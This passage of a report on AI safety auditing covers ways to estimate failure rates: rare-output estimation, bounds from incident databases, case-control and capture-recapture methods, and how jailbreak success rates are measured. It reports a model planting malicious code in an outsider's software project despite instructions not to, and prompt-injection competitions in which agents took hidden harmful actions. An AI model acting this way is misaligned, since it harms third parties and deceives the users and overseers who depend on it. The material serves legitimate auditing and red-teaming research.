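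Jones and colleagues tested the method by asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used up to 1,000 to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these tests, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether the worst query's risk would exceed one half and was correct 75% of the time.

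The forecast relies on the test queries resembling those in later use, and on the line staying straight beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast fails when a rare type of query is missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while 10 billion prompts in use will include about 100. The scores from the ordinary prompts may be no use for predicting these rare cases.

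They then tried the method on real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models, and underestimating risk is the dangerous kind of error in a safety audit.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst risks become easier to forecast. The training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but typically by a factor of only about three on the toxic prompts. A developer could use this method, but an outside auditor has to audit the model as it is.

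### Estimating very small probabilities

Other methods try to estimate the probability of a rare failure itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on a problem where they could check the answers. They fed random text of several kinds to three very small language models and asked how often each model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of text. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

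Wu and Hilton compared two approaches, and both did better than plain random sampling. Importance sampling makes the rare output more common in the sample, then corrects for the change. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered sample as in normal use counts as a thousandth of a failure, just as auditors weight cases by their selection probabilities. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates how often values drawn from it would produce the rare output. It can give an estimate even when nobody has found an input that triggers the failure, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits.

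Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's tests. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. The best form of activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. It splits the model's internal state into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which they may not be.

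Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. If one case in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those reaches the next, the probability of passing six stages is one in a million, even though each step has a probability of one in ten. Their estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but varied more from one token to the next. An auditor who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates might still prefer the older method. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not safety guarantees, partly because the method may explore internal states that no real text could produce. They tested it on the same very small models, so it is unclear how well it works on large ones.

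Other successors study larger models and whole answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Angell and colleagues also estimated the probability of a harmful answer by altering the model's internal activity to make such answers more common, then reweighting the results to correct for this. These estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

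This method needs access to the model's weights, and the altered model must fail in the same ways as the original. It also needs a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, the estimated failure rate for a typical request cannot fall much below 0.1%, however safe the model is.

Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training that made a failure rarer, then run that change in reverse until the failure becomes common. They measure the rate there and extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the original model. In one example, a model sometimes wrote code that could leak a secret through its running time. Two thousand ordinary samples would typically contain no failures, while 1,024 samples from the altered model contained 124.

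Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including some for failures that occur only a few times in 100,000 answers. The two worst were eight times too low and five times too high. The method assumes that the line stays straight all the way back, and the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. Importance sampling on the same altered outputs was sometimes much worse. In one task its estimate was about 77 times too low, because the altered model never produced the failures that the trained model made.

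Most of these estimates apply to a fixed prompt or an artificial set of prompts, and small changes in wording can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts. When another model reworded the request without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimate rose to 19%.

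## What can still be estimated from selected reports

The methods described so far need a sample of use or access to the model. An auditor who has only a collection of reports can still estimate some things, but has to make assumptions about unreported failures.

### A minimum and a maximum

Dividing the number of confirmed failures in a collection by the exposure gives a minimum failure rate, whatever the reporting probability. System A, the invented system with 100 reports from 1,000,000 uses, has a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 uses.

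To get a maximum, the auditor has to set a limit on the share of failures that go unreported:

**maximum failures = reports ÷ (1 − largest plausible share unreported)**

| Largest plausible share unreported | Maximum failures | Range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.01% to 0.02% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.01% to 1% |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 0.01% to 10% |
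| No limit | 1,000,000 | 0.01% to 100% |

Only one in ten of System A's failures led to a report, so its true failure rate was 0.1%. The range in the 90% row just includes this rate. An auditor who assumed that at most half of all failures go unreported would get a much narrower range that excludes the true rate.

Economists call this approach partial identification. The data and the stated assumptions narrow the answer to a range, and collecting more reports in the same way doesn't narrow it further. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this type for data with missing outcomes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying them to incident databases to test a model of how automation turns failures into harm.

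Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks, and customers report the outcomes of 8,000, including 400 failures. If the other 2,000 tasks all succeeded, the failure rate is 4%, and if they all failed, it is 24%. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of tasks with no known outcome. The auditor could narrow it by assuming that the unknown tasks failed at most three times as often as the known ones, or at most 15% of the time compared with 5%. The upper limit would then be 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. Readers who find that assumption too generous can substitute their own.

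Sometimes the range is too wide to be worth giving. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a quantity if the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Under that rule, an auditor of System A would have to give no estimate if the unreported share could exceed 99%.

### Trends adjusted for exposure

An auditor who only wants to know whether a system is becoming safer doesn't need to know the reporting probability. If it stays the same from one period to the next, it cancels out:

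**change in failure rate = change in reports ÷ change in exposure**

Each change is the later figure divided by the earlier one. If reports double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, assuming people are as likely to report a failure as before. If they have become twice as likely to report one, the rate has fallen by two-thirds.

Mengesha and colleagues adjusted for exposure in their study of US users who turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The incident databases held only a handful of individual cases, so the researchers estimated failures, as well as exposure, from other published figures.

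| What they needed | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Published counts, with straight lines between them | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
| Share of those users in the US | Usage statistics | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | Web traffic to the main AI platforms | About 75%, falling to about 60% |
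| Users with such a conversation in a given week | OpenAI's estimate of October 2025 | 0.15% |
| Conversations in which the chatbot fails | OpenAI's tests of its own models | About 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

For January 2024, 140 million × 18% ÷ 75% gives about 34 million US users of all chatbots. If 0.15% of them had one such conversation a week, there were about 50,000 conversations a week, and the chatbot failed in about 30,000 of them. Adding up the months gives 2.4 million failures in 4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million failures in 12 million conversations for 2025. Failures grew by a factor of 1.67 while conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its 2024 level.

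The annual totals don't show how sharply failures fell within 2025. The same figures imply roughly 150,000 failures a week in July and about 29,000 in December. The December estimate is slightly lower than the one for January 2024, even though there were about seven times as many conversations in December 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues label a trend "mitigating" when exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when harm per exposure rises while exposure rises or holds steady. Here they gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59% and "escalating" 10%. The rest went to "unclassifiable", for trends too weak to call. The weights come from a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The weights depend on these two factors, which the researchers chose by rough judgement.

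The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure percentage. If their user numbers were 30% too high throughout, harm and exposure would both be 30% too high and the failure rate would stay the same. The fall in the failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests, in the last row of the table.

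Those tests used conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were difficult, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations. The direction of the trend may still be right, since OpenAI separately estimated a 65% fall in substandard responses in real use. But OpenAI made both measurements, and some or all of the improvement could be an artefact if its graders had become more lenient or its standard for a good response had changed. The tests also include no model older than GPT-4o, so the percentage for early 2024 is a guess.

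Other companies' chatbots are less likely to reverse the result. If they handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 44%, well below 60%. Companion chatbots could be a worse problem for teenagers, who use them heavily, and an average over all users would hide it.

The rise in the number of failures is less certain than the fall in the rate, because the rise depends on applying the 0.15% share from October 2025 to both years. If the true share in 2024 had been 0.3%, there would have been 4.8 million failures that year, and the number would have fallen in 2025.

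The databases allow a rough check. Individual cases tripled in both, as did exposure, so the failure rate would be unchanged if the reporting probability had stayed the same. If the failure rate instead fell to 0.56 of its former level, the reporting probability must have risen by a factor of 1.8. Lawsuits and press coverage could easily have caused that rise. The number of cases is also small enough that it could have tripled by chance, and the cases describe people who came to harm, which is a much narrower outcome than a bad reply.

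Some harms have no usable measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

### Comparing failures with non-failures

A collection of failure reports becomes more useful if the auditor can add a random sample of cases in which the system worked. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it to political scientists who study war. Their data had 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 (0.34%) were wars. Researchers who kept all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs could avoid up to 99% of the cost of collecting data and lose little precision.

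The shop's refund chatbot shows how this works. It failed in 110 of 1,000 Spanish conversations and 90 of 9,000 English ones. Suppose an auditor has all 200 failures and draws one in ten of the sound conversations:

| | Failures | All sound conversations | Sampled sound conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 110 | 890 | 89 |
| English | 90 | 8,910 | 891 |

The failure rates in this sample are 55% for Spanish and 9% for English, while the true rates are 11% and 1%. The sample rates can't be used as estimates of the true rates, because they would fall if the auditor drew more conversations without failures.

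The odds ratio can still be estimated from selected reports. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of sound conversations. Across all conversations they are 110/890 for Spanish and 90/8,910 for English, a ratio of 12.2. In the sample both odds are ten times too high, so their ratio is still 12.2. If under-reporting left only half of the failures in each language in the collection, both odds would halve and the ratio would again be unchanged. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the failure rates, which is 11 here.

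To recover the rates themselves, the auditor needs one more number, the overall failure rate *r*. If a group accounts for a share *f* of the failures and a share *s* of the sound conversations, then:

**failure rate in the group = (*f* × *r*) ÷ (*f* × *r* + *s* × (1 − *r*))**

Spanish accounts for 55% of the failures and 9.08% of the sound conversations. With an overall failure rate of 2%, the formula gives a failure rate for Spanish of 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.089) = 11%, which is correct.

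Auditors who want to compare many characteristics at once can use logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Selecting on the outcome distorts only the model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. King and Zeng correct it by subtracting this quantity, where *y* is the share of failures in the study:

**ln[((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*) × (*y* ÷ (1 − *y*))]**

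For the chatbot this is ln(49 × 200/980) = ln 10, which undoes the tenfold difference in sampling. Weighting each case is an alternative that works better if the model is slightly wrong. King and Zeng also show that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even with thousands of cases, and give a separate correction. They advise that it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five times as many non-failures as failures.

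The overall rate could come from a small random sample that a grader checks only for failures, or from a figure the provider has published. If the auditor knows the overall rate only roughly, the result is again a range. *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies* (King and Zeng, 2002) builds on Manski's work to calculate such ranges. If the chatbot's overall failure rate is somewhere between 1% and 5%, the rate for Spanish conversations is between 5.8% and 24%. The ratio of the Spanish rate to the English rate varies much less, from 9.5 to 11.6.

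These estimates are valid only if the failures and non-failures come from the same population. King and Zeng (2001) warn against comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients sought care and got the right tests, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the causes of going to hospital. A gallery of chatbot mistakes has the same problem, because the people who post screenshots differ from ordinary users. If Spanish-speaking customers were half as likely as English-speaking ones to report a failure, the odds ratio in the shop's complaints would be 6.1 instead of 12.2.

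King and Zeng suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same cancer test and turned out not to have the disease. An auditor of the shop could similarly compare justified complaints with complaints from customers whom the chatbot had answered correctly. The result would hold only for customers who complain.

### The overlap between two collections

When two collections cover the same kind of failure over the same period, auditors can use the overlap between them to estimate how many failures are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

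Suppose one collection has 200 entries, another has 150, and 60 failures appear in both. The second collection contains 60 of the first one's 200 failures, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all failures, then its 150 entries imply a total of 500:

**total failures = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500**

The two collections list 290 different failures between them, which leaves about 210 of the estimated 500 missing from both. Chance alone gives that total a margin of error of about 80.

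The method assumes that a failure's presence in one collection doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor break this assumption because both compile news reports. A failure that makes headlines is likely to enter both, and one that no journalist covers is likely to enter neither. The two collections therefore share more cases than the method assumes, and because it divides by the number of shared cases, the estimated total is too low.

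The error can be very large. Suppose there are 5,000 failures and journalists cover 500 of them. One database picks up 40% of the covered failures, and the other independently picks up 30%. They will have about 200 and 150 entries and share about 60, as before, so the estimate will again be 500, which omits the 4,500 failures that journalists didn't cover.

Copying has a similar effect. If the compilers of the second collection took 20 of the 60 shared entries from the first, they found only 130 entries on their own, 40 of which are also in the first. The estimate then rises to 200 × 130 ÷ 40 = 650.

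Some errors make the estimate too high instead. If the auditor failed to match half of the shared failures because the two collections described them differently, the estimate would double to 1,000. Collections that specialise, for example in different languages, also share too few cases. An auditor who has matched the entries carefully can reasonably treat the estimate as a rough minimum if both collections depend on the news. A better second source, such as a company's support tickets, would record failures without relying on the news.

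### Methods from drug safety

Drug regulators have long worked with selected reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in suspected side effects, and nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore look for disproportionality, meaning that a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. An auditor could do the same with a collection of 1,000 reports about AI agents:

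| | Deleted files | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other agents | 60 | 840 | 900 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the ratio of the two shares, (30/100) ÷ (60/900) = 4.5. The reporting odds ratio is the ratio of the odds, (30/60) ÷ (70/840) = 6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. Agent X easily meets all three conditions.

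These ratios don't change if people report all of one product's failures more readily. If users became twice as likely to report any failure by Agent X, the counts in the first row would double and both ratios would stay the same.

But publicity about one failure distorts proportional reporting ratios. Suppose a video of Agent X deleting someone's files spreads widely, and reports of deletions by Agent X triple from 30 to 90 although the agent behaves as before. The ratio for deletions rises from 4.5 to 8.4. The extra reports can also hide other problems. If data leaks made up 20 of the original 100 reports about Agent X and 10% of the reports about other agents, their ratio was 2.0, just enough for a signal. After the video, the 20 leaks are among 160 reports and the ratio is only 1.25.

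*Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that attention from the media and regulators can increase reports of adverse events even when the events have not become more common. Drug researchers call this notoriety bias. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that attention to one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs, and that reports tend to surge after a launch and then decline. Developers release new AI models every few months, so an auditor could easily mistake a launch surge for evidence that a model is dangerous.

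A high ratio doesn't mean a product is dangerous, either. If the developer of Agent X fixed half of its other failures, reducing them from 70 to 35, the ratio for deletions would rise from 4.5 to 6.9 even though the agent had become safer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that reports in its older database could not be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The warning is broader for its new system, launched on 11 March 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). Visitors to the public dashboard must acknowledge that the data alone cannot establish event rates, show changes in them over time or compare them between products (Association of Immunization Managers, *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). The reasons given in the notice are possible under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use the products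 (quoted in Reed Smith, *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators*). The corresponding quantities in an AI audit are the probability that a failure is reported and the amount the system is used.

Cutroneo and colleagues regard disproportionality as a first screening step before a careful reading of the individual reports. False alarms are unavoidable. An auditor who tested 1,000 combinations of agent and failure, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, would expect about 25 false alarms. The method is best used to decide which failures to look for in a representative sample.

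### Replaying an incident

An auditor who can run the model can also recreate the situation from a well-documented report many times and count how often the model fails. This estimates a conditional rate, the chance of failure once the model is in that situation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a replay in October 2026. During one of its hacking exercises in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a software project maintained by a real person unconnected with the exercise. Unlike for most entries in a collection, the total number of runs is known for this incident. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests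 found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, set up the replay as follows:

1. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
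3. They let a model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access imitated the responses of its tools.
4. They had another model classify whether it went on with the attack, counting preparations as well as attempts.

Each model had 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. Ten models continued the attack in 42% of their runs overall. Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 31%).

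The 42% is an average over ten models and nine versions of the summary, so it is not the failure rate of any one system. A different choice of models or clarifications would have produced a different figure.

To see whether the behaviour extended beyond the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises, again with simulated tools:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
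|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% if the 300 runs are independent, or 3% if the three runs of each exercise always had the same outcome. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

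Even within these exercises, the simulation may have affected the rates. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain their low rates.

A replay counts harmless runs too, but AISI chose this situation because something had already gone wrong in it. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the replay of the original incident began when Mythos 5 was about to attack. To estimate the failure rate across all use, an auditor would have to multiply the failure rate in such situations by how often they arise, then add the failures that arise in other ways. The replay doesn't measure how often such situations arise. At an attack rate of 60%, they would lead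 to 600 attacks per million tasks if they arose once in every 1,000 tasks, but 0.6 if they arose once in every million.

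## Measuring failures that attackers provoke

A risky situation that someone creates on purpose has no natural frequency. Jailbreak lists leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Even with a complete log, the success rate would depend on the attackers as well as the model. Attackers drop methods that fail, copy those that work and stop once they have what they want. They also differ in skill, and a model that resists 10,000 clumsy attempts may fail within an afternoon against one skilled person.

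A jailbreak that an auditor can reproduce shows that the safeguard can be broken, but not how much effort that takes or how often people do it in real traffic. Effort and frequency need different measurements, since a safeguard that takes an hour to break may still fail rarely if hardly anyone attacks it.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the proportion of successes among deliberate attempts to provoke a failure, under a stated limit on the number of attempts. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published figure is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker got the model to answer, regardless of how many attempts each one took.

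The number of attempts allowed therefore matters a great deal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a tester tried 100 such requests 100 times each, about 100 of the 10,000 attempts would succeed. The tester could report a success rate of about 1% of attempts or about 63% of requests.

Readers can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If one of the 100 requests worked every time and the rest never did, the rate would be 1% under either count. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of the spread when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 chat models' answers. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries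 rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

An attacker may succeed just by repeating a request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of three graders counted a success. When it answered each request 100 times, with randomness set to a common software default, a language-model grader counted half of the requests as successes.

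Some of that half may be grading errors, since the 100 answers included incoherent and irrelevant ones. More attempts give the grader more chances to be wrong. If each harmless answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the grader would report a success on about 63% of requests that the model had refused all 100 times.

### Requests, graders and useful answers

The choice of requests can inflate an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack. Many were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

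Graders can disagree even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight types of attack on three models. One type ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, according to a grader that looked only for standard phrases of refusal. The same type ranked last, at 2.7%, according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. Grader error rates that differ between systems, like those Fiedler measured, also distort comparisons of attack success rates.

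An answer can break the rules and still be no use to an attacker, because some attacks make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An auditor shouldn't count on attacks having this effect. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which draws most of its 28 jailbreaks from experienced testers, found that frontier models stay capable when jailbroken. To avoid counting useless answers as harmful, Cunningham and colleagues count an answer only if it meets at least half as many criteria on a checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards.

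### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate measure its quantity. Calling a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate, for example, would fail the first condition however many patients took part.

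Some published comparisons of jailbreaks contain this mistake. In one, a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The comparison sampled 392 answers to each request for the new method and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but it sampled only one answer for the established method. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try becomes a 98% chance of getting at least one.

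Chouldechova and colleagues also compared plain repetition with the results of a large study of 17 jailbreak methods. The best method in that study succeeded on 88% of requests to a Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries at each. Repeating the unaltered requests 50 times, with randomness turned up, succeeded on 83%. The two tests used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 methods had scored below 60% on that model. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many answers each could collect and how the search was organised. One attack had led the other by 32 percentage points on the same model, but trailed it by 50 after the changes.

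To meet the two conditions, an auditor has to write down before testing what counts as success, what population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker may know and do. The auditor should then check the grader separately for each system and each type of attack. Nguyen and colleagues note that equal allowances still don't guarantee equal effort, because one attack may do far more computation than another before each attempt.

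### Effort as the denominator

An auditor can instead measure how much effort the first success takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers searched each system for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because it still had a publicly known weakness. On the later system, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

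A success rate would have hidden this progress, since the testers broke both systems and the finished attacks performed similarly. But two tests don't establish a general trend. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and that even well-defended ones were often much easier to break outside biology. More capable models were hardly more robust (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

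FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures attackers' effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Across all domains, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one set of tools. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

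Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts. They paid outsiders to attack successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and recorded a serious break whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
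| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the last row is based on a single break. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments along the way, so the improvement is plausible but not proven.

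Figures for the hours needed to break a system can suffer from the same selection problem as any gallery of failures. The person who broke the production version took 30 hours, but all the attackers together spent about 1,736 hours for that one serious break. Quoting only the 30 hours leaves out everyone who found nothing. The results also depend on who takes part. In the paid programme, nobody found an attack that got the third version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

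Testing a new safeguard on old attacks takes less work than testing it on new ones, but usually makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a fixed sample of earlier attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, and 0.5% of the time once filters checked both its inputs and its outputs. A later version of the filters did even better, but the paper warns that this result may not be representative because no attacker had yet targeted that version.

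### Competitions that recorded every attempt

Public competitions can supply the missing failures. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal this in its reply to the user. The organisers logged 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. If the organisers had kept only these submissions, the success rate would have been 12.8%.

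The most and least robust models in the competition show how many figures one event can produce:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts per success | about 200 | about 12 |
| Target behaviours provoked at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 selected past successes | 2.5% | 45% |

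For the last row, Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model. This left out the failed attempts, and both rates were about five times as high as in the competition. Testing a system with a jailbreak collection involves the same selection.

In the same replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that difference may be due to better safeguards, and some may be because nobody had designed an attack for the newer model.

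Successes on every model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so attackers had not run out of ideas even where rates were lower. In an earlier event, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded, and participants provoked every target behaviour on every model. When the researchers then used a selection of the attacks, ten queries were enough to bring the success rate per behaviour close to 100% for most models. The event's overall success rate was 3.4%, almost the same as the later competition's 3.2%, but the models, targets and rules all differed, so the similarity isn't evidence that agents failed to improve.

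### How often attacks succeed in real traffic

Competition rates can't stand in for real ones. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers would seldom know. The rate in real traffic has two factors:

**successful attacks = number of attacks × success rate per attack**

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a month, and 100,000 of them contain an attack. Casual users make 99,000 of the attacks and succeed 0.1% of the time, while skilled attackers make 1,000 and succeed 30% of the time. That gives 99 + 300 = 399 successes, or about 0.4 per million conversations. Applying the competition's 3.2% success rate to all 100,000 attacks would give 3,200, about eight times the true number. If someone then posts a working jailbreak and the casual users' success rate rises to 10%, successes jump to 10,200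 a month even though the model hasn't changed.

The mix of attackers is hard to observe. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025), a study of more than 2 million real conversations, found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations. This suggests that many attackers don't resemble competition experts. But the data included conversations from communities devoted to jailbreaking, so it can't show how common attacks are elsewhere.

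A provider could estimate the number of attacks by two-phase sampling of its logs, although the software that screens the logs may miss the same attacks as the safeguard. The number of blocked requests can't replace this estimate. Anthropic's production safeguards flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, but that share includes harmless queries and leaves out any attack that got through.

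For severe harms, the number of successful prompts matters less than the number of people who complete a harmful project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of such harms as the number of projects attempted, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage done. The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to work, and safeguards lower that chance by using up their time.

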